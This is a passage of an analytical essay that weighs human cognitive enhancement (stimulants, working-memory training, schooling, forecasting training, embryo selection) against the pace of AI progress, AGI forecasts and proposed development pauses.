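Stimulants seem to help mainly children who have ADHD or sleep too little. Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, analysed data on American children aged 8 to 11, including 337 who had taken a prescribed stimulant on the day of testing. Among children with ADHD, those who took a stimulant had better grades and test scores than those who did not. Children who slept too little but took a stimulant had grades as good as those of well-rested children who took none.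 Well-rested children without ADHD did not have better grades or test scores if they took a stimulant, although they reacted about a tenth of a second faster on a memory task.

Brain scans are consistent with this. Children on stimulants had patterns of brain connection similar to those of children who slept longer. Stimulant use was not associated with a significant difference in the networks that direct attention.

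However, these children were not randomly assigned to take stimulants. Kay and colleagues also defined ADHD strictly, and only 18 per cent of the children on stimulants met their definition, while 75 per cent met looser criteria that included past cases. Many of the children on stimulants whom the team counted as free of ADHD had therefore probably had some form of it, so they are a poor guide to what a stimulant does for a child who never had ADHD.

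According to the review *Sleep deprivation*, 400 mg of modafinil significantly reduced the decline in working memory in adults who had been awake for 36 hours. Repeated doses may not prevent decline during longer periods without sleep, and may make people overconfident.

More good hours are still useful, even without a higher IQ. A researcher who goes from three good hours a day to four does a third more of her best work. The extra time helps most with tasks that many people could do when alert, and least with problems that nobody can solve even on their best day. More sleep could supply some of those hours, since about half of children and adults get too little, according to Kay and colleagues. An older review, *Pills or Push-Ups?*, concluded that drugs were no more effective than sleep, exercise or computer training.

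The effect of electrical brain stimulation is harder to sum up in a single average, because it depends so much on where the electrodes are placed and which test is used. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment in which a weak current over one area of the brain helped people learn numerical material but made their use of it less automatic. A current over a different area had the opposite effects.

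### Why memory training stays narrow

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it, as in mental arithmetic. People with better working memory also tend to reason better, so psychologists hoped that training it would raise intelligence. In a common exercise called n-back, the player watches a series of letters and responds whenever the current letter matches the one n places earlier. As the player improves, the program increases n.

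Psychologists call improvement on tasks similar to the trained ones near transfer, and improvement on tasks that have little in common with them far transfer. The gains from training shrink quickly as tasks become less like the trained ones. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises a meta-analysis of 87 studies that found effects of about 0.8 on the trained tasks or very similar ones, 0.3 on other working-memory tasks and less than 0.1 on tests of skills such as verbal ability and arithmetic.

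Even the small far-transfer effects may not be real. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli et al., 2019) combined several earlier meta-analyses. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tests with an effect size of 0.30, or 0.19 after corrections. On distant tests, such as reasoning and language, the effect size was 0.12, or 0.01 after corrections. Video games, chess and music lessons did no better.

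Sala and colleagues kept only the studies in which the control group also did something mentally demanding. People who believe they are training their brains may try harder on the final test, and people in a control group that only waits have no reason to believe this. They also adjusted for journals being more likely to publish successes. A typical study had about 20 people per group, enough to detect an effect of about 0.9 but not a realistic one of 0.3, so small studies that report success have probably overestimated the effect.

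A newer meta-analysis, *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found more encouraging results. It pooled 55 studies of healthy people and distinguished two kinds of training. Training in updating, which includes n-back, had an effect of 0.12 on results outside working memory, including intelligence tests and school achievement. Training in remembering lists or positions had an effect of only 0.01.

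But Fu and colleagues did not require the control groups to do anything demanding. Sala and colleagues also found 0.12 before their corrections, and restricting the comparison to active control groups was enough to reduce it to 0.03. Fu's 0.12 could therefore largely reflect the participants' expectations.

Individual experiments have had mixed results. *Unraveling the Link Between n‐Back Working Memory and Algebraic Ability in Adolescents* found that adolescents who trained on n-back did not improve at algebra. In *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children*, a study of 89 children, six sessions of training appeared to improve exact calculation but not estimation. It is also unclear how long the near-transfer gains last, because too few studies retested people later for Sala and colleagues to include the results.

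### What a year of school adds

School is also mental training, but it covers many subjects and takes thousands of hours. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob published the main meta-analysis of its effect on intelligence. They pooled 142 estimates from 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants and found a gain of roughly 1 to 5 IQ points per additional year of schooling, according to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*. That paper used genetic variants linked to longer schooling as a natural experiment, and its own estimate was 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 points.

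Comparing people who left school early with people who stayed would exaggerate the effect of schooling, because more able pupils tend to stay longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob used studies that tried to avoid this problem in different ways, and the results varied with the method.

The largest estimate, 5.23 points, came from comparing children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are weeks or months apart in age but have had a year's difference in schooling. The comparison shows that a year of lessons raises test scores, but part of the difference may disappear once the later starters have had the same lessons.

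The estimated gain from laws that lengthened compulsory schooling is 2.06 IQ points per added year. Norway, for example, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, and different areas made the change at different times, more or less at random. Military tests of more than 100,000 men at age 19 showed an average gain of 3.7 points per added year, according to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*.

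The estimate for a year of higher education was 1.20 points, but it is much less certain. These studies compared people who had scored equally on an earlier test and then had different amounts of education. But a single test measures ability with some error, so among people with equal scores, those who went on to university were probably somewhat more able from the start. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that the effect shrinks once researchers account for this error, and questions whether there is any effect at all.

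Researchers also disagree about what improves. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* points out that schools mainly teach knowledge and learned skills, though these may also help people to reason. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found gains in all the broad types of ability they examined, and the gains persisted across the life span. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 American children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling improved working memory and reasoning as well as knowledge. Two years of schooling made more difference than the children's polygenic scores for cognition did. Sala and colleagues, however, count *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* among the studies supporting the view that learning carries over only to tasks that share elements with what people practised.

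An extra year of compulsory school adds about as much as embryo selection does for a typical couple, and a change in the law can give that year to a whole generation of pupils. But compulsory schooling offers little to the people who now work on AI, most of whom spent many years in education. The only estimate that applies to them is the disputed one for higher education.

### Expertise and trained judgment

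Years of training can turn a beginner into a surgeon or a chess master, but the skill largely doesn't transfer to other fields. Sala and colleagues cite evidence that experts perform markedly worse even when they move to a different speciality within their own field. People who excel in several fields seem to do so because they learn quickly. Expertise is therefore most useful when it is clear which skill a job needs. Otherwise, general ability is more useful.

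Forecasting lies somewhere between the two, because nearly every important decision involves estimating how likely something is. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers for a tournament that the American intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers estimated the probabilities of political events around the world. Some, chosen at random, first took a tutorial of less than an hour, which taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened.

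The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives an event a 70 per cent chance and it happens, the difference is 0.3 and its square is 0.09. A forecast of 80 per cent would have produced 0.04. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) reported in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* that training improved these scores by 6 to 11 per cent compared with the control group over the four years. Intelligence and practice also improved accuracy, largely independently of the training.

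This is a good result for an hour of training, and the benefit carried over to questions the tutorial had not covered. But all the questions were of a similar kind, with clear answers that usually arrived within months, so we cannot tell from the tournament whether the same training would improve judgments about a technology that does not exist yet.

### The gains compared

The first premise of the collapse argument is that the gains are small. This is true of general ability in adults, since none of these methods has reliably raised the IQ of someone who has left school by more than a point or two. But training can improve particular skills a great deal, so the premise is false for those. In the table, only the gains in IQ points can be compared directly.

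| Method | Size of the gain | Delay | Duration | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | 1 to 3 IQ points for a typical couple | About 20 years | Probably lifelong | Moderate: studies of siblings, but no selected child has grown up |
| One dose of a stimulant | 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations on simple tests, no clear gain on harder tasks | 1 to 2 hours | Hours | Moderate: many trials, most of them small |
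| Extra year of compulsory school | About 2 IQ points | One year, plus the time until the pupil starts work | Decades | Strong: large natural experiments |
| Extra year of higher education | About 1 IQ point or less | One year | Uncertain | Weak: abler people get more education |
| Working-memory training | About 0.2 standard deviations on similar tasks, close to 0 on others | Weeks | Uncertain | Strong that it does little for other abilities |
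| Forecasting training | 6 to 11 per cent better accuracy scores | Less than an hour | At least months | Good: randomised over four years, but on one type of question |

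## The size and pace of AI gains beside human ones

According to the second premise of the collapse argument, AI's lead over people is far larger than anything moderate enhancement could add, and it is growing. No single scale measures both the 7 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos and a year of progress in AI. Three narrower comparisons are possible: whether AI completes tasks that no human had managed, how fast it improves, and how much of its work people can buy at what price.

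### Why "an IQ of 300" means nothing

IQ only ranks people against one another, so a score too high for anyone to hold does not correspond to any amount of ability. An IQ of 300 is one such score, because on the normal curve about one person in 10⁴⁰ would reach it, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived.

Scores designed for AI have a related problem. To say how big an improvement is, we need an interval scale, on which each unit always means the same amount, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has such a scale for AI. For example, the research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, much as an IQ test combines its subtests. OpenAI's GPT-5 first scored 2.7 on this index and now scores 150 because Epoch changed the units. The distances between models also depend on the curve Epoch assumes when it converts test scores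 into ability.

Games come closest to a true scale of ability, because we can estimate players' odds of winning from their results. But the best chess programs never lose to a person, so their odds would be infinite, and as Lewis says, we would hesitate to call them infinitely better at chess. They win mostly by avoiding the clear mistakes that people eventually make.

We can still use these measures to rank models and people, and a ranking is sometimes enough for the collapse argument. Moderate enhancement leaves people within or close to the human range. If an AI does something that the most capable people tried and failed to do, moderate enhancement probably couldn't close the gap at that task, whatever scale we use to measure it.

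### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics suit this comparison because very able people have often worked on them for decades without success. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked such problems by how often research papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Thirty-two were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. People had been resolving fewer than one a year on average, with a maximum of four in a single year, and the new rate is equivalent to 64 a year.

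Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes further figures from the same analysis, covering the top 300 problems. AI systems, alone or with people, solved 88 of the 95 problems resolved in 2026, and people working without AI solved the other seven.

Counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim, made up a fifth of the AI results that djbinder counted among the top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The AI results were therefore not mainly counterexamples, even though a fast computer can search through many candidates.

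The results are also cheap. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and released papers on 372 of them in October 2026. It counts 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases, and it has withdrawn three proofs. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the average computing cost of a result at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per success including failures is about 11 times that, which is still no more than a few months' pay for a doctoral student.

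One of these papers concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers occur. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis places them all on its centre line. Mathematicians had excluded them only from a thin, narrowing part of the strip. OpenAI's model excluded them from an eighth of the strip's width on each side. Less than seven weeks later, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's model, Claude, to prove the whole hypothesis.

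Counting mentions measures how well known a problem is, not how hard it is, and OpenAI's model left nine-tenths of its list unsolved. People were still solving a famous problem now and then and might have solved many of the 32 given enough decades, but no group of people has ever worked at this pace.

### How fast the models improve

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress with what it calls a time horizon. Its staff find out how long human experts need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then run the models on the same tasks. A model's horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR fits a curve of this form:

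chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^α)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the horizon, and α determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 40 hours and α is 1. The model then completes only half of all 40-hour tasks, so nobody could rely on it to finish a week's work. It completes 80 per cent of 10-hour tasks, and reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about 24 minutes.

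*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

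Even people who follow these figures closely have underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks. METR has since added longer tasks, but for most of them it has estimated how long humans take instead of measuring it.

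A model with ten times the horizon is not ten times as able. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. If ability grew in proportion, those months would have added more of it than all of AI's previous history, which Lewis finds implausible. He suggests that the time people need for tasks rises exponentially as the tasks get harder for them. If so, an exponential rise in the horizon could reflect steady growth in ability.

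The time horizon also depends on which people METR times. Its own engineers, who knew its code, did some maintenance tasks on that code about ten times as fast as the experts it had brought in, so a task measured at ten hours for a newcomer can take one of them an hour.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports how well the company's agents, programs that carry out work in many steps, do on jobs its own researchers give them. The agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 per cent in March. The odds of success are a better guide to the change, because a percentage cannot keep doubling. They rose from 3 successes for every 10 failures to more than 8 for every 10.

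Human ability changes much more slowly. Choosing the best of ten embryos adds about 7 IQ points once a generation, or about 0.3 points a year if a generation lasts 25 years, and only in families that do it. The Flynn effect raised average test scores about as fast across whole populations, without any selection.

### Copies and prices

A company that has trained one capable model can run thousands of copies of it day and night, while a child born from a selected embryo is one person who will start work in about twenty years.

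Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. Some prices have fallen faster. The price of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Epoch also reported, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

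| Trend | Factor per year | After 5 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the cost of a given test score | 13 | 370,000 | 7 × 10²⁷ |
| Growth in the length of task that models complete half the time | 10 | 100,000 | 10²⁵ |
| Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5 | 98 | 9 billion |

After five years at the first rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about a quarter of a cent. This 370,000-fold fall in price would not mean that AI had become 370,000 times more intelligent.

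The nearest human equivalent is the supply of very able people. If every child gained 7 IQ points, the share of people at 160 or above would be about 6.5 times as large once those children had grown up. AI prices fall by the same factor in about nine months. If only one child in a hundred gained the 7 points, there would be 5.5 per cent more people at that level, and AI prices fall by a similar proportion in about eight days. Comparing headcounts with prices is rough, but the difference in pace is very large.

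The last column of the table shows why nobody should extend these trends for 25 years. Within twelve years, the length of task that models can complete would exceed the age of the universe. Suppose the world spends $100 billion a year on AI chips and they become a million times cheaper. Buying 9 billion times as much computing power would still take $900 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. Growth in chip sales has already slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023. The fall in cost must slow too, since every calculation uses some electricity. The cost trend also covers only tests that models can already pass, so it can't be used to predict when they will pass harder ones.

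The human figure won't stay fixed for 25 years either. Genetic scores are still improving, so parents in 2050 may be able to gain more than 7 points.

Human attention also limits how much people can use cheap AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its research staff, up from less than one before June. But eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they replace. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

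### Where people still do better

Most of the evidence of rapid progress comes from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Automatic checking makes it easy to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for success. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in these two fields, and cautioned that progress might not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check.

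Results vary widely even within one model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs. Results on OpenAI's research tasks were also uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models.

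METR added some tasks that require judgment to its suite. In one, models had to design a test of AI that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff graded the designs. Faisal reports that none was good enough to use. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A year ago METR's staff put every design clearly below their standard, but they now rate Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline. These tasks are too few to show how fast models are catching up with people.

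Epoch AI got a similar result with work from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The writer and investor Ramez Naam tried to measure the difference between tests and real work. He used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to calculate the length of task that models could complete 80 per cent of the time. According to Faisal, this was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 to 41 times as long. The 16-minute figure is compatible with OpenAI's 46 per cent success on tasks of two to four hours, because success can fall slowly as tasks get longer. A researcher who needs dependable help must still give the agent much shorter tasks.

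Science also requires people to judge which ideas will work. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into forecasting questions. Some asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date. GPT-5.4 answered 49.1 per cent of these correctly, about as well as tossing a coin, while always answering no would have scored 57 per cent. When asked which of four methods would lead to an advance, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79.2 per cent of the time.

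In one case, GPT-5.4 had to predict whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a new kind of drug could strengthen the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening their side effects. It predicted that they would not, because so specific a finding was unlikely to appear by then, but the finding did appear. The reasoning was sensible, and a human expert might well have given the same answer. Wu and colleagues do not report how well people did on these questions. GPT-5.4 also scored only about one percentage point better on advances from before its training data ended, so the wording of the questions may explain part of its failure. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in models that are now out of date, but it does not show that people predict better.

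### What the second premise may claim

In mathematics, the premise is true for proving or refuting stated conjectures. AI solves famous problems much faster than the ablest people ever did, and almost anyone who gained 7 IQ points would still be less able than some of the mathematicians who failed to solve them. The evidence does not cover choosing which conjectures are worth stating, because people chose the problems.

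On software tasks that a computer can check, AI is faster and cheaper than people, and its lead is growing quickly, but it is not yet as reliable. An engineer who finishes a week-long job nine times in ten is more dependable than a model that finishes it half the time, though a company may prefer to run the model ten times and keep a version that passes the tests.

In AI research, agents do a large and growing share of the routine work, while OpenAI's staff still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. METR's grading of test designs suggests that people were better at those decisions in November 2026, although the division of labour alone does not prove it. The claim that AI already leads is false for this kind of work, and a small human gain would add to an advantage that people already have. The premise also allows for AI taking the lead "soon", which the improvement in METR's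 grades over the past year makes plausible.

None of these measurements covers persuading a legislature, negotiating a treaty or deciding whom to trust, so the second premise is a guess for that sort of work.

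## Whether enhanced people would be ready in time

The third premise of the collapse argument is that the gains would come too late. Parents who choose an embryo in December 2026 will have a baby in the autumn of 2027, and that child could start a doctorate in about 2050. If superhuman AI arrives before then, a gain of forty IQ points would hardly matter more than a gain of two.

### Does current AI mostly copy people?

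Benson-Tilsen, who wants much stronger genetic enhancement than any clinic offers, conceded in 2026 that genetic methods are almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. But he thinks nobody should be very confident that it will, and that a probability above 80 per cent is too high.

He uses "AGI" to mean a system that can form new ideas and use them to improve itself. Such a system could probably take over the world soon afterwards. He doubts that today's models are close to this. He thinks they are skilful roughly where people have left plenty of examples to learn from, so their rapid progress mostly reflects how much human knowledge companies have trained them on. He also expects AI to help little with the most important AI research, because writing code isn't the bottleneck there.

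The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are hard to reconcile with the first of these claims. Claude had no human proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy. Reinforcement learning can teach a model methods that nobody demonstrated. Benson-Tilsen mentions this kind of training but treats human examples as the main source of ability. He could still reply that people posed the problems, and that METR's staff found none of the models' test designs good enough to use. That leaves a narrower gap than the one he described, in choosing questions and inventing concepts.

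His second claim has weakened too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite an estimate by METR that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration comes from AI. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In August, the AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group that includes Lifland and Halstead, mentioned preliminary tests by P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to judge which research is worth doing. The tests covered only judgments that researchers could verify, but they suggest that AI can help with more than code.

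### When forecasters expect AGI

Some of the later dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May. The panel includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

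The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75 per cent chance of 2065 or earlier. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Multiplying the experts' figures by 80 per cent gives a rough overall chance of AGI of 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. On those odds, a child selected today would probably start her doctorate before AGI arrived.

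Lifland and colleagues expect events to move much faster. They all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. At that point, an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think superintelligence itself could arrive as soon as next year.

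Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. An AI could automate AI research before it outperformed professionals in every office job. The AI Futures Project also forecasts what would happen if only technology limited the pace of development, while the panel's dates may include other delays. Neither difference seems enough to explain a gap of more than twenty years.

The panel's shorter-range forecasts have already proved too cautious. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks 3.4 hours long 80 per cent of the time. METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The experts gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. If this measure has been doubling every 3.6 months, like METR's main one, it passed eight hours in about October 2026.

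Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

The shorter forecasts have changed considerably. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) found that several prominent forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, while everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland's date for the automation of coding moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 in three months. Forecasters who revise their dates this quickly should not be very sure of 2027. Still, recent forecasts have mostly erred by being too late, so the shorter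 ones deserve more weight than the panel's medians.

### What ten years would be worth

Benson-Tilsen argues that enhancement is worth speeding up even if the short forecasts are probably right, because it would help if they are wrong. He supports this with a calculation based on a hazard rate, h, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already.

Suppose enhanced people would find a way to prevent an AI catastrophe in year 50, and that extra funding now would bring the solution forward to year 40. The extra speed matters only if AGI arrives between those two dates. The chance of reaching year 40 without AGI is (1 − h)⁴⁰, so the chance that it arrives in that decade is:

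(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰

With h at 5 per cent, this is 0.129 − 0.077 = 0.052. In about 87 cases out of 100, AGI arrives before year 40 and both solutions are too late. In about 8 cases, it arrives after year 50 and either solution would be in time. In the other 5, it arrives between years 40 and 50, and only the faster programme's solution would be in time.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Even odds of AGI within | Chance of no AGI by year 40 | Benefit of a solution in year 40 instead of year 50 |
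|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 45% | 8.2 percentage points |
| 5% | 14 years | 13% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 7 years | 1.5% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.013% | 0.012 |

The expert panel's answers correspond to a yearly chance of about 2 per cent, close to the rate at which the extra decade is worth most. At 20 per cent, which is nearer to the short forecasts, the extra decade is worth about 400 times less than at 5 per cent. Benson-Tilsen would point out that the stakes are enormous, since even 0.012 per cent of eight billion lives is almost a million. But the same money might save more people if spent on work that produces results sooner.

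The 20 per cent row is probably too pessimistic, because it is based on a constant yearly chance of AGI. If AGI still had not arrived by 2040, the most likely explanation would be that some hard problem stood in the way, and forecasters would lower their estimates for the following years. Suppose the chance is 20 per cent a year for ten years and 2 per cent a year after that. The benefit is then 1.1 percentage points, about 90 times as much as with a constant 20 per cent. Such a long tail is plausible, since in August Halstead expected companies to automate coding by 2030 but left a 20 per cent chance that they would not have done so by January 2035.

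Other assumptions make the benefit look too large. The formula treats the solution as certain to work and AGI as certain to be catastrophic without it. If the enhanced people had a one-in-four chance of success, and AGI had an even chance of turning out well anyway, the 5.2 points would shrink to 0.65.

In *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), Benson-Tilsen modelled a more detailed version. He assumes that no enhanced person contributes for the first 20 years after the method becomes available. The group then completes ten stages of research in sequence, each taking two years on average, so a solution comes on average 40 years after the method becomes available. With a 5 per cent hazard rate, having the method in 5 years instead of 10 reduces the risk by 2.3 percentage points, and having it in 10 years instead of 20 reduces it by 3.2. With a 20 per cent hazard rate, the first figure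 falls to 0.006. He notes that all such figures should be lower to allow for the chance that the group fails.

Neither version supports moderate enhancement. Both assume a group able to solve the problem, and Benson-Tilsen means people up to seven standard deviations above the mean. The 1 to 3 points that a typical couple gets from embryo selection would not produce such a group in any year.

### Stopping AI development first

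Yudkowsky and Soares do not think enhancement could work during an AI race. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they write that even people well beyond Einstein's level probably couldn't solve alignment quickly enough. A large number of enhanced researchers would need years or decades, so governments would have to stop AI development first.

Benson-Tilsen also calls a pause a top priority, but he asks what people would do with it. If nobody made progress on a lasting solution, a pause would only postpone the danger. If more capable people are the only lasting solution, getting them a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

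The same formula can show how much a pause would help. Suppose the pause starts now, AGI cannot arrive during it, and enhanced people will have a solution in year 40. If the pause lasts P years, AGI could arrive first only in the remaining 40 − P years, and the chance that it does not is (1 − h)⁴⁰⁻ᴾ.

| Length of pause | Chance the solution comes first, if h is 5% after the pause | If h is 10% | If h is 20% |
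|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| 5 years | 17% | 2.5% | 0.04% |
| 15 years | 28% | 7.2% | 0.4% |
| 30 years | 60% | 35% | 11% |

A short pause adds little because most of the 40 years still lie ahead when it ends. The hazard rate could also be higher after a pause than before it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that if companies kept building data centres during a pause and the agreement then collapsed, they would resume the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power. His group therefore wants any such agreement to provide for destroying the new data centres if it fails.

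A 30-year pause would be much longer than the one his group recommends. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to slow development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group puts the chance of this or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a decade would probably not be enough to solve alignment if only humans did the research. The plan instead relies on trustworthy AI systems, about as capable as human researchers but much faster and more numerous, to do much of the work.

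A commenter on the scenario thought strict limits on computing power could provide an extra 15 to 30 years. Another proposed dismantling the factories that make advanced chips, which would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild.

### How long stronger methods would take

The AI researcher Beren Millidge estimates that large-scale genetic enhancement would take at least 40 to 50 years to produce benefits. The programme he describes would make eggs from ordinary body cells, create huge numbers of embryos, edit and select them over several rounds, and grow the chosen ones in artificial wombs. Scientists have made working eggs this way in mice but not in humans, and as far as he knows nobody has grown any mammal from fertilisation to birth in an artificial womb. He expects such methods to be in wide use in 15 to 30 years, with at least another 20 before the children contribute much to science. They would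 then need more time to solve alignment.

A smaller programme could start sooner because women could carry a few thousand pregnancies, so it would not need artificial wombs. AI might also speed up the laboratory work, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. But the children's upbringing would take just as long, so even a method ready tomorrow would produce no researchers until about 2050.

Enhancing adults would avoid that delay, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that strong methods for adults would arrive any sooner. Geneticists can learn which variants matter by studying people already alive, whereas testing a treatment for adult brains requires volunteers, each of whom might take a year to provide a single result. Adult brains are also less flexible than children's, and it is hard to deliver drugs and implants to them. He expects the research to take decades unless a government funds a project on the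 scale of the Manhattan Project, which he says he would probably join.

The writer kman, who co-wrote an online proposal to make adults more intelligent by editing their genes, now calls that proposal far too optimistic. In a comment on *AI 2040: Plan A*, kman said that adult enhancement seems much harder than genetic engineering before birth, and that the latter is quite likely to work within a couple of decades.

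Some people want enhancement to reach nearly everyone, which would take even longer. Kokotajlo thought that raising most people's intelligence by three standard deviations would take at least 40 years even if everything moved very fast, because most parents would not accept the technology until the first enhanced children had grown up.

### What each method could do in a pause

Suppose a pause begins in December 2026.

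| Method | After 5 years | After 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulants | Available from the first day | No further delay | No further delay |
| Forecasting training | Available from the first day, and tested on five-year questions | Tested on questions that take over a decade | Tested on questions that take decades |
| Extra year of compulsory school | First pupils aged about 21 | About 31 | About 46 |
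| Embryo selection as now sold | Children selected today aged 4 | 14 | 29 |
| Large-scale genetic enhancement, on Millidge's estimate | In development | First children at the earliest | Oldest children about 15 |
| Strong enhancement of adults | Very unlikely | Perhaps, with a huge project | Possible, but nobody has a proven method |

In thirty years, a child selected as an embryo today would have spent about six years in research, with an advantage of a few IQ points at most. There would also be very few such people unless embryo selection became much more popular early in the pause. Large-scale genetic enhancement would not produce a single adult in that time, even on Millidge's fastest schedule. The premise that the gains come too late is therefore true for genetic methods unless AI development stops for decades or AGI takes about as long as the expert panel expected.

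Thousands of able students could enter alignment research and complete a doctorate during a five-year pause, without any enhancement of their general ability. Training them would probably do more in that time than any of the genetic methods.

The timing objection does not apply to drugs or short training courses, and neither needs a pause. Nobody has shown that stimulants improve demanding work in healthy, well-rested people, but within a year researchers could finish a trial large enough to detect even a small effect. Forecasting training improved predictions about events a few months away, but decisions about AI often depend on what will happen in five or ten years. Researchers would have to wait that long to find out whether the training also improves longer-range predictions.

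## Whether a slightly abler person checks AI work better

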